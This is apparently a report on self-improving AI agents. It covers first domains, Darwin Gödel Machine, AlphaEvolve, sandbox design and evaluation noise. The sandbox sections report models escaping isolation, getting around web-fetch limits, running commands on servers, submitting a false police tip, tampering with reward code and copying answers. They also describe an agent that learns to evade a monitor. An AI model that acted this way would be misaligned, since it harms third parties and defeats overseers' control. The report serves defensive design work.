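Ordinary agents have also been concentrated in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February 2026 study of its customers' agents. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. The study does not separate self-improving agents from others. It probably also overstates software's share of deployments, because it counts individual actions, and a programming agent may edit files dozens of times in one job. According to a later Anthropic report, the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than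 doubled since late 2025.

In the February study, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions. That is an upper bound, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not. This figure and the 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible are both averages, so they are poor guides to any particular software job.

In the study's data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic suggests that this works unusually well for software because people can test and compare the output before releasing it. In law,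 medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so this kind of supervision may not work as well there.

Tests may cover only part of what a program should do, and some pass or fail at random. An agent may also learn to pass the tests without fixing the fault. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task better. Ren and colleagues add that changes to an agent's scaffold can fit one benchmark or one project's conventions too closely and fail elsewhere.

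Not all software work is low-stakes. Anthropic had its model Claude rate groups of similar actions on a scale from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Releasing fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, the same as responding to fire emergencies, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. These scores allow only rough comparisons, but they fit the reasoning about reversibility. A faulty patch harms nobody on a copy of the code, but on a live shopping site it can lose orders before anyone restores the old version.

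### An agent that rewrites its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out to build a practical relative of Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine that uses tests instead of proofs. They chose programming because the agent is itself a program, so changing it is a programming task. They state as a key assumption that an agent that improves on a programming benchmark should also get better at improving itself.

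The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands and view or edit files. Its language model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so only the scaffold could change.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have produced few descendants, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
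3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a small set of programming tasks, and promising agents go on to larger sets. For SWE-bench, these had 10, 60 and 200 tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last step is much looser than the update gates described earlier, which reject any version that fails to improve. This helped in the SWE-bench run, where the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their own parents, in rounds 4 and 56. When the researchers instead kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. They could keep weak agents in the archive because no archived agent did live work. An operator can copy the approach by keeping a varied archive for the search and applying a strict gate to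 whatever goes live.

After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the first. The table includes tests with other models and on the benchmark the search had not used.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
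| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages. The first agent scored about the same on the 50 tasks used in the search as on the full benchmark, but the best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks and only 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of its apparent gain was therefore specific to the 50 tasks, or came from lucky scores that the search selected. The remaining gain is large. Gains transferred unevenly between benchmarks, and the agent developed on Polyglot improved by only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. A company should expect the same kind of loss when it moves an agent from practice cases to its own work.

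The changes were ordinary engineering. The agent learned to view selected lines instead of whole files and to replace a particular piece of text. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. A programmer could read these changes and undo any of them.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in language model fees. Zhang and colleagues kept the agents in sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access. They did not use the agents in real software development, so the results are evidence of improvement only on benchmarks. The results date from May 2025, and the models used are now old.

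Later systems have changed how the search works. According to Ren and colleagues' survey, the Huxley–Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify by estimating how well the agent's descendants will do, instead of looking only at the agent's own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents lets the system edit the procedure that produces the modifications, and that its gains extend across domains. This weakens the case for programming as the only natural place to begin, because the agent's job and its self-modification no longer have to be the same skill. Making that procedure editable also leaves the operator with fewer fixed parts to rely on.

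### Programs for Google's data centres

In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind introduced a programming agent that had already improved systems in daily use at Google. AlphaEvolve mostly improves other programs and improves itself only indirectly. It keeps its best programs and builds on them, and one of them sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. In 2025 this feedback loop took months and its gains were moderate. AlphaEvolve is still useful evidence about first domains because, like a self-improving agent, it needs failures with minor consequences and a reliable score.

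*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to encryption code and outlines how the system works. An engineer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the program, and the system compiles and scores each result. It stores the best correct programs in a database and draws examples from it for the next round.

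One of the first uses was job scheduling. Google's scheduler, called Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine may run out of memory while many of its processors are still idle, and that idle capacity is then stranded. AlphaEvolve looked for a better formula for ranking the machines that could take a job, and found this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 8 cores and 80 gigabytes free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to machine A because the last two terms of the formula penalise imbalance between c and m. On machine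 B, the job would have used half the free cores and left most of the memory idle until other jobs could use it.

Google scored the candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested the winner on recent workloads that had not been used in the search. The winner beat the formula in use, and Google rolled out the new formula to all its data centres. By May 2025, it had been running for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Measurements after the release matched the simulator's results.

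Until release, the stakes of AlphaEvolve's work on Google's data centres were low, because it never controlled them and a bad formula in the simulator wasted only computing time. The formula also ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a poor ranking could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that lacked room for it. Google preferred this method to training a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug the result. The stakes at release were still considerable, since a poor formula would have wasted capacity everywhere at once. The test on unseen workloads was meant to catch such a formula.

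Three other projects involved code closer to the hardware. A kernel here is a small program that performs one heavily used calculation on a specialised chip.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | How Google guarded against errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How a kernel splits large matrix multiplications into pieces | The underlying calculation stayed the same; half the collected problem sizes were kept for testing | Kernel 23% faster; Gemini's training time down 1% |
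| Low-level code for attention, a core calculation in language models | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then confirmation by experts for all possible inputs | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips | Verification that the new circuit still did the same job | Unnecessary bits removed |

The checks became stricter as mistakes became harder to contain. Splitting a multiplication differently changes its speed but not the mathematics, so a bad candidate was only slow. Changes to the attention code could produce wrong answers, so experts had to confirm that they didn't. A manufactured chip can't be restored to an earlier version, so the designers had to verify that the change was correct before the chip was made. The gain from the chip change was also smaller than it might seem, because other design software independently found the same saving at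 a later stage.

In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that Google engineers now routinely use AlphaEvolve in designing new AI chips. It also took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken months. In the database system Spanner, it cut extra writes to storage by 20%. Other developers have built open versions of the method, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The method still needs an automatic evaluator, which rules out most of the natural sciences except for work that researchers can simulate or automate.

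### Short training runs with one score

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a much smaller system that one person can run on a single graphics processor. Its agent tries to improve the program that trains a small language model. According to the blog techntrek (2026), the project has three files. The agent may not change the first, which prepares the data, but it may freely change the second, which is the training program. The third contains instructions that a person writes in plain English. The agent also can't install new software or alter the evaluation.

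Each experiment gets the same training time, about five minutes, so the agent can run about 12 an hour and 100 overnight. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, and a model that predicts text better needs fewer bits. Scores stay comparable when the agent changes the model's vocabulary, and the fixed time allows a fair comparison between large, slow models and small, fast ones. However, the search finds the best model for five minutes of training on one particular machine, and the best model may be different on another.

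Karpathy let the agent run for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. He then applied all 20 to a larger model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is stronger evidence than the scores of the individual experiments, because changes that help a small model often fail on a larger one. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. Some of those gains came from adding new parts to the model's design, which an ordinary search over settings could not have done.

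About 97% of the experiments in the first round produced nothing worth keeping. That failure rate is acceptable when a failure uses a few minutes of computing and leaves a useless small model, but it would rule out almost any job in which each attempt reached a customer. For such jobs, an agent has to search on recorded or simulated cases first, as AlphaEvolve did with past workloads.

The agent in autoresearch improves another model, and its own instructions change only when a person rewrites them, so it is not strictly self-improving. It would be if it could also edit those instructions, or if the improved training program were used to produce its own next model. People disagree about whether AI research would still be a harmless first domain in either case.

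### What businesses have used these systems for

Google DeepMind now offers AlphaEvolve to other companies through Google's cloud service, and in May 2026 it reported results from several early customers.

| Company | What AlphaEvolve worked on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, payments | Training of a large AI model | Twice the speed, with better quality |
| FM Logistic, logistics | Route planning | 10.4% better routes; over 15,000 km saved a year |
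| WPP, advertising | Parts of models that analyse campaigns | 10% more accurate than manual improvements |
| Schrödinger, drug and materials research | Models that predict forces between atoms | About four times as fast |

These companies work in very different industries but gave AlphaEvolve similar jobs. Klarna, for example, used it to speed up the training of a model rather than to approve payments. In each case, the system could score a candidate solution by its speed, accuracy or distance before anyone used it. A company in a high-stakes industry can therefore start with the technical work behind its products and leave decisions about customers for later.

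The figures come from the seller, which chose the customers to feature, so we can't tell from them how often such projects fail. Some of the projects may also have been small. If FM Logistic's 10.4% refers to distance, the routes involved totalled about 144,000 kilometres a year, which is modest for a logistics company.

LinkedIn's own account of its support agent, described earlier, is better evidence about self-improvement in live work because the agent revised its own prompts and LinkedIn published the size of its trial and the results for both versions. LinkedIn also chose a harder domain than most of Google's customers did. When the agent sends someone to the wrong queue, that person waits longer for help, and no simulator can fully predict how people will phrase their problems. But the conversations supply new examples every day, and human agents can still correct a misdirected case.

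### Drafting documents for drug regulators

OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a tutorial on building self-improving agents, departs sharply from the usual pattern by starting with the documents that drug companies submit to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Preparing these documents is slow, expensive and prone to mistakes, which matter because the submissions determine whether and when a drug reaches patients. OpenAI states that human experts are still needed to check the facts and regulatory compliance.

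The tutorial's task is much narrower than that description suggests, since the agent doesn't write or submit an application. It summarises about 70 sections of a publicly available sample document on an injected form of pyruvate, and a loop revises its prompt when the summaries score badly. A bad summary harms nobody, the document contains no trade secrets, and anyone can compare a summary with its source. By the criteria for a low-stakes domain, the exercise itself is a reasonable place to start.

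A drug company using the same set-up for real submissions would have much less protection. Four graders score each summary. One counts how many of the source's chemical names appear in the summary, one checks that the length is near 100 words, one measures the summary's overall similarity to the source, and the fourth, a language model, judges whether the summary preserves the important facts. Only the fourth checks for false statements, so a summary with the right chemicals and the wrong dose could do well on the other three.

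Even the chemical check is weaker than it looks. A summary passes with a score of 0.8, so it can omit one chemical in five. The program also searches for each name as a plain string of letters, and its list includes "P", the symbol for phosphorus, so any word with a capital P, such as "Pyruvate", counts as a mention of phosphorus. A programmer could fix this in a few minutes, but until then a self-improving agent would treat the faulty score as correct. The example also includes a second agent that checks each summary against Part 11, a US regulation on electronic records and signatures that has little bearing on whether a summary is accurate.

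Mistakes in this domain can also stay hidden for a long time. A failed software test shows up within minutes, but a wrong figure in a submission might be noticed only when a regulator asks about it months later. By then, the agent could have made the same kind of mistake in many other documents. Mistakes are caught quickly only if an expert checks each summary against its source soon after the agent writes it. With that check, summarising for internal use could be a tolerable first domain, and the expert's corrections would give the agent better feedback than the four graders do.

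OpenAI says it wants people to move gradually from detailed correction to high-level oversight. In this domain, that would remove the check that makes the agent's errors tolerable. A company could still reduce human checking of items that a program can verify exactly, such as whether a number in the summary matches the source, but it would need to keep expert review for claims about what the numbers mean.

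## How much does a sandbox reduce the cost of failure?

Most of the agents described so far made their mistakes on a disposable copy of something, such as a code repository or last month's workload. A sandbox extends this to everything the agent touches. It can make a failure almost harmless if the effects stay inside and no later version of the agent carries the fault out.

### What a sandbox isolates

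To sandbox an agent, an operator has to isolate several things separately, because isolating one does not isolate the others. For the ticket sorter, they are as follows.

| Resource | In a closed sandbox | If the operator leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent can change only a copy of the ticket records | A faulty clean-up script deletes the company's records |
| Processes | It can start and stop only its own programs, within limits on memory and time | A runaway program slows everything else on the machine |
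| Network | Outgoing connections fail unless they are on a short list | Emails, forms and uploads reach outsiders |
| Credentials | It has test passwords that open nothing real | It can do whatever the password's owner can do |
| Spending | The run stops when a fixed budget is used up | A loop runs up a bill overnight |

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens with which a program proves its identity. An agent usually needs at least one real key, because its language model runs on another company's computers and the model's owner charges for each call. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that a sandbox for security tests block every outside connection except the one to the model, and that the key be kept outside the sandbox. A small program that the agent can't access can receive each request, attach the key and forward the request to the model,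 so the agent never holds the key.

### Ways to build one

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. It starts in about a second, so an operator can run hundreds at once, but a flaw in the shared core may let a program out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. It uses more memory and starts more slowly, but a program must get through another barrier to reach the host. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions, such as editing a presentation. A virtual machine is the safer default for a self-improving agent that writes and runs its own tools, since nobody has reviewed those tools in advance.

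Containers and virtual machines limit where the agent can act, but the agent also needs something to act on. One option is a program that simulates a real service. A crude simulation returns fixed replies, while a better one keeps track of changes, so that a ticket stays closed after the agent closes it. A language model can also play the service. Anthropic did this in tests of a model it had deliberately trained to misbehave. A second model simulated the result of every action, so the first model's attempted attacks never reached a real system.

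The other option is to install a second copy of the real software and fill it with test data. The copy behaves more like the live system because it runs the same code, but it takes more work to maintain. Invented tickets tend to be tidier than real ones, but real tickets contain sensitive data, which could leave the sandbox in the agent's memory when the operator releases that version of the agent.

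Many operators will want a mixture, for example a virtual machine that holds a copy of the ticket software and a simulated mail server.

### One failed action, from attempt to reset

Suppose the ticket sorter detects that customers often report the same problem twice, and writes itself a tool to merge duplicates. The tool wrongly treats all tickets with a blank subject line as one ticket. The sandbox is the mixture just described, with 5,000 invented tickets, 400 of which have no subject.

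1. The agent calls its new tool. A program outside the sandbox compares the call with a list of permitted actions and lets it through, because the agent may merge tickets in the copy.
2. The tool merges the 400 tickets into one, deletes the other 399 and emails each of those customers that the case is closed. The simulated mail server records the emails and delivers none.
3. The tool then tries to post a summary to an outside messaging service. That address is not on the list, so the connection fails. A monitor ends the run and alerts an engineer.
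4. A recorder outside the sandbox writes the log entry.
5. The evaluator finds 399 tickets missing, and the update gate rejects the new version.
6. The operator's software destroys the virtual machine and starts another from a saved image, with all 5,000 tickets in place.

| Log field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent version | Candidate 41 |
| Action | Merge duplicates, 400 tickets |
| Effects | 399 tickets deleted, 399 emails captured |
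| Blocked | One outgoing connection, address not on the list |
| Response | Run ended, engineer alerted |
| Verdict | Rejected |

On the live system, an engineer could have restored the tickets from a backup, but 399 people would already have read that nobody was going to help them.

The recorder has to be outside the sandbox because an agent that can delete its log may do so even if it isn't trying to hide anything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad access to files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it.

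Unlike a fixed agent, a self-improving agent loses the chance to learn from a failure if the reset wipes everything, but keeping its notes can preserve a bad lesson. The ticket sorter might correctly note that blank subject lines don't mean duplicates. It might also note that it should merge fewer than 50 tickets at a time because large merges end the run, which would teach it to avoid the alarm. When Anthropic added a similar monitor to its training environments, it modified the monitor so that training would not reward the model for evading it. An operator can put notes from sandbox runs through the update gate, like any other proposed change.

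### Openings to the real world

Few useful jobs can be done using only copies of real data and systems. An agent that researches suppliers needs the web, and one that checks an invoice may need the real accounts. Each such connection allows some failures to do as much harm as they would without a sandbox, however well the operator has isolated the rest.

A sandbox can't undo what an agent does with real credentials. If the refund agent runs in a sealed virtual machine but holds a working key to the payment service, its refunds are real, and resetting the machine doesn't recover the money. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They also warn about permissions that nobody checks after launch, which are a greater concern for a self-improving agent because it may have acquired new tools since then.

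Web access carries risk even when the agent seems only to be reading, because ordinary pages contain forms, and any form the agent submits goes to somebody. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed a series of cases in which Claude models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

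Several of the cases began with an obstacle. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool and then ran its calculations on the university's server by a route nobody had offered it. Anthropic calls this pattern "persistence", which Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) describes as working around a restriction when the task can't be completed as given.

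The best-documented case is a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it filled in the tip form. It wrote that the sender remembered someone near a street named on the page who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

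Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The tip was marked as spam in police records and never reached the centre that vets tips. The department found no breach of its systems but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

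Anthropic judges that all these cases had minimal real-world impact, and the known facts support that. But the tip did little damage because of the police department's spam filter, not because of anything Anthropic had arranged. The process that produced the tip could have produced others for more than two months. The single decision did little harm, but the correction delay was very long.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An earlier cutoff covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic has dropped some public tests and taken others offline, which is a real loss because developers normally run the standard web-search tests on the live internet. Its new safeguards blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them. This is encouraging but weak evidence,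 since Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

### When the walls fail

In most of the October cases, the agents had internet access because someone had given it to them. But agents have also escaped environments that were supposed to be closed. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had circumvented the controls isolating them from the internet during security tests, and had broken into some of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp what it meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which repaired the environment but didn't change the agents' behaviour, and within days the agents were online again.

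The Anthropic incidents described earlier had a simpler cause: an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt had told the models they had no internet access. When Anthropic published that account, it had reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search of the transcripts missed a fourth incident, from January, which was discovered only in August. OpenAI later reported that a misconfigured environment at the same partner had also left its models connected to the internet.

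Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to let the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Checking the configuration takes little effort and would help any operator. Having an agent try to escape makes more sense for a large laboratory than for a company that uses an agent to sort tickets.

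These conditions were extreme, since the tests rewarded breaking into systems and the models ran without their usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure on the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and scaffold. That should reassure someone who deploys a fixed agent for office work. It is less reassuring for a self-improving agent, which edits its own instructions and scaffold, so the operator would have to lock the parts that restrict its behavior.

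Impossible tasks seem to have made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through unauthorised channels. Anthropic now tells evaluators to confirm that every exercise has a solution. A ticket that fits none of the available queues is a milder form of the same problem, and the operator can give the agent a way to report that no queue fits and stop.

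The incidents may also have legal consequences. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, it has only sent requests for information. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If that reading holds, a developer could lose the exemption when its agent escapes the sandbox. The dispute concerns the developers of large models, and a firm that only uses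 one has different duties.

### Keeping the score out of reach

Even a sandbox that an agent can't escape fails if the evaluator is inside it, because an agent that can edit its own score can raise it without improving. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which cheating had earned reward or could have. In later security simulations, the model was willing to tamper with the program that calculated its reward. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as much. The experiment supports the concern that a self-improving agent may tamper with its evaluator if it has learned that cheating is rewarded.

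The remedy is to score the agent's work outside its sandbox. When the agent finishes, an outside program copies the result, scores it in another environment and returns the score, perhaps with a few failures to learn from. The held-out cases never enter the agent's sandbox. The update gate, the list of permitted actions, the spending limit and the log also belong outside, because changing any of them could let a worse version through or hide what the agent did.

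A sandbox should hide the evaluator's answers as well as make its files read-only, because an agent can copy any answers it can see. OpenAI found an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software but instead obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. The evaluator also needs protection from the agent's code. If it has to run that code, it should do so in a fresh, separate sandbox and discard the sandbox afterward.

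Once the prompts, notes and tools that the agent developed on invented tickets pass the gate, the agent uses them outside the sandbox on real tickets, with real credentials in place of the test passwords. A merging tool that mishandles blank subjects could pass because no test ticket had one, and it would then delete real tickets on its first day. Only the evaluator could have prevented this, by catching the fault before the tool left the sandbox.

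### What agents learn from imitations

Because a sandbox isolates the agent from the real system, the agent learns how the simulation behaves instead. Suppose a simulated payment service either makes a refund or reports an error. The refund agent learns to retry after any error, which is safe in the simulation and raises its score. But the real service sometimes pays the refund and then loses the connection before confirming it. The agent treats the lost connection as an error and retries, so the customer receives the money twice.

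Resets can also teach an agent bad habits. If the sandbox is always restored, deletions have no lasting consequences, and the agent may start deleting things as a convenient way to tidy up. The operator can counter this by having the evaluator penalise destructive steps even when the final result is correct.

Two of the October cases show how easily a practice task can have real effects. In one, a model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it expected one more confirmation page and submitted the form several times.

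Habits also spread from one practice environment to others. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that didn't mention one, a habit it had picked up in environments that did. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove this and another habit, and changed the environments. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. A company building its first simulated help desk has little reason to expect fewer faults.

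Telling an agent that nothing around it is real can make an escape more harmful. In the incidents at Anthropic's partner, the models mistook real companies' systems for part of the exercise. One model correctly suspected that they were real but talked itself out of it. Anthropic now recommends stating limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated, so good conduct in an obvious sandbox is weaker evidence than it seems.

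An operator can narrow the gap by building the simulation from recorded replies of the real service, including slow and garbled ones, and by regularly comparing the simulation with the service on requests that change nothing. How well this works depends on the domain. Google's data-centre simulator, described earlier, predicted the live gain accurately because it replayed real workloads. Customers are harder to simulate because they react to what the agent does, and they may react differently once the agent has changed.

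### Cheap failures and postponed ones

A failure in a sandbox does little harm if everything it damages can be restored and the evaluator detects that something went wrong. Examples include crashes, endless loops, deleted test records and emails to invented customers. An agent can fail in these ways thousands of times while it searches for an improvement.

If the evaluator misses a fault, the sandbox only postpones the harm until release. The evaluator is likely to miss faults triggered by inputs absent from the test data, habits that work in the sandbox but not in real use, and harm that builds up slowly or depends on how people respond.

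As an invented example, suppose a faulty version of the ticket sorter costs $0.50 in computing when it fails in the sandbox and $1,000 when it runs live for a day before staff correct it. If the gate wrongly passes one faulty version in 200, the average cost of a faulty version is 0.50 + 1,000/200 = $5.50, about 180 times less than without the sandbox. Released faults account for $5 of that, so a better evaluator would save more than cheaper computing. If staff come to trust the sandbox and check live tickets weekly instead of daily, each released fault costs up to $7,000, and the average can rise to $35.50.

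The sum leaves out the damage an agent could do if it escaped the sandbox. Missorted tickets can do only so much damage, but the language model inside a ticket sorter can do far more than sort tickets, and after an escape the damage is limited by the model's abilities rather than by its task. Anthropic makes a similar point about its security tests, which had looked low-risk because nothing inside them was real. The chance of an escape is probably very small for an ordinary office agent, but nobody has published a rate that an operator could put into the formula.

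A sandbox therefore can't make a high-stakes domain low-stakes. A wrong approval in live work will still cost up to $300, however long the refund agent has practised on invented customers.

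## Can the evaluation tell a better version from a worse one?

A self-improving agent gets better only if its evaluator can identify the better versions. Scores vary by chance, so a worse version sometimes outscores a better one. The evaluator may also reward something other than good work, so that a version consistently scores higher without being more useful.

The ticket sorter's new prompt line, described earlier, fixed 13 of the 300 held-out tickets and broke four. If the line were worthless, each of the 17 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a result this good would be about 2.5%, the same as getting 13 or more heads in 17 coin tosses. That is fairly good evidence if the agent tried only one line. But if it tries ten worthless lines that each change 17 results, there is a 22% chance that at least one does this well, and the agent will propose that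 one.

### How small an improvement can a test detect?

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) define an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that self-improving agents usually stall because of poor resolution, meaning that the agents come up with useful changes but the scores are too noisy to identify them.

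The study tested seven improvement methods on six models and four benchmarks, though not in every combination. Four of the methods rewrite text that the agent reads, such as prompts, memories and "skills" (short written guides to a kind of task). The other three change the scaffold more widely, and two of them edit its code. The model weights stayed fixed. The study included 1,030 complete improvement runs and more than 2.1 million test attempts. Most earlier papers relied on a single run of each method.

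Repeating everything allowed Zeng and colleagues to separate two sources of variation, each measured as a standard deviation.

- σ is evaluation noise, or how much the score changes when the same version takes the same test again.
- τ is run-to-run variation, or how much the true quality of the final version differs when the same method starts again from the beginning.

A method that someone runs once and tests once has a score variance of τ² + σ². To detect a true difference of Δ between two methods, a researcher needs N independent runs of each:

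N ≥ 2 × ((z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

The z values come from the normal distribution and depend on how certain the answer must be. α is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the usual 5% gives a first z value of 1.96. β is the chance of missing a real difference, and 20% gives a second z value of 0.84. The formula includes a factor of 2 because both methods' scores are noisy.

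On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks that an agent does by typing commands, the combined standard deviation √(τ² + σ²) is typically about 4.1 percentage points. To detect a gain of 3.4 points, the formula gives 2 × (2.80/3.4)² × 4.1² ≈ 22.8, or 23 runs of each method. Zeng and colleagues chose 3.4 points because it was the median lead of a new method over the strongest competing method in 171 results from nine papers. None of those results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one run.

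| Benchmark | Runs per method for a 1.2-point gain | For 3.4 points | For 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents) | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, because the formula squares Δ. With one run of each method, a researcher would identify the best of four text-rewriting methods on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

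An operator usually only needs to know whether a finished version beats the current one, which is easier to determine. Both versions already exist, so τ drops out and the formula needs only σ to give the number of tests per version. If σ is 4 points, detecting a 3.4-point gain takes about 22 tests of each version, which is much less work than 22 complete improvement runs. Repeating the test averages out the agent's own variation, but it can't make up for test cases that are too few or too unlike the live ones.

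### Picking the luckiest version

An improvement method must choose between candidates in every round, usually after testing each only once or twice. To find out how well such choices work, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills and tested each at least eight times on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They then applied common selection rules to only the first one or two attempts at each task.

None of the rules for choosing the better of two skills did better than a coin toss. Picking the skill with the higher score found the better one 49.7% of the time, and the rules built into two published methods found it 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the full record of an attempt were right 45% to 49% of the time.

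Some skills were better than others, but their advantage was small. In a second set of 100 skills, choosing the best one for each task raised the estimated success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. Most of that gain was luck, since the same procedure would have given 58.4% if all the skills had been equally good. Real differences between skills account for the other 3.4 points. This supports the hypothesis, but it also suggests that changes with larger effects would help as much as better tests.

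The errors add up over many rounds. Zeng and colleagues retested every version that two of the methods had produced, with eight attempts per task instead of one. The methods' own scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points. In the retest, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. A method that always keeps the higher-scoring version also keeps versions that scored well by luck, so an operator following those scores would have seen steady progress while the agent stayed about the same or got worse.

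In a further experiment, scoring each candidate on its average over 16 attempts per task, instead of on a single attempt, raised the final test score from 61.4% to 64.4% on average, and from 64.8% to 72.7% for the best of 16 runs. With single attempts, an ordinary candidate would sometimes score as high as 80% by luck. Later candidates couldn't beat that score, so progress stopped within four rounds.

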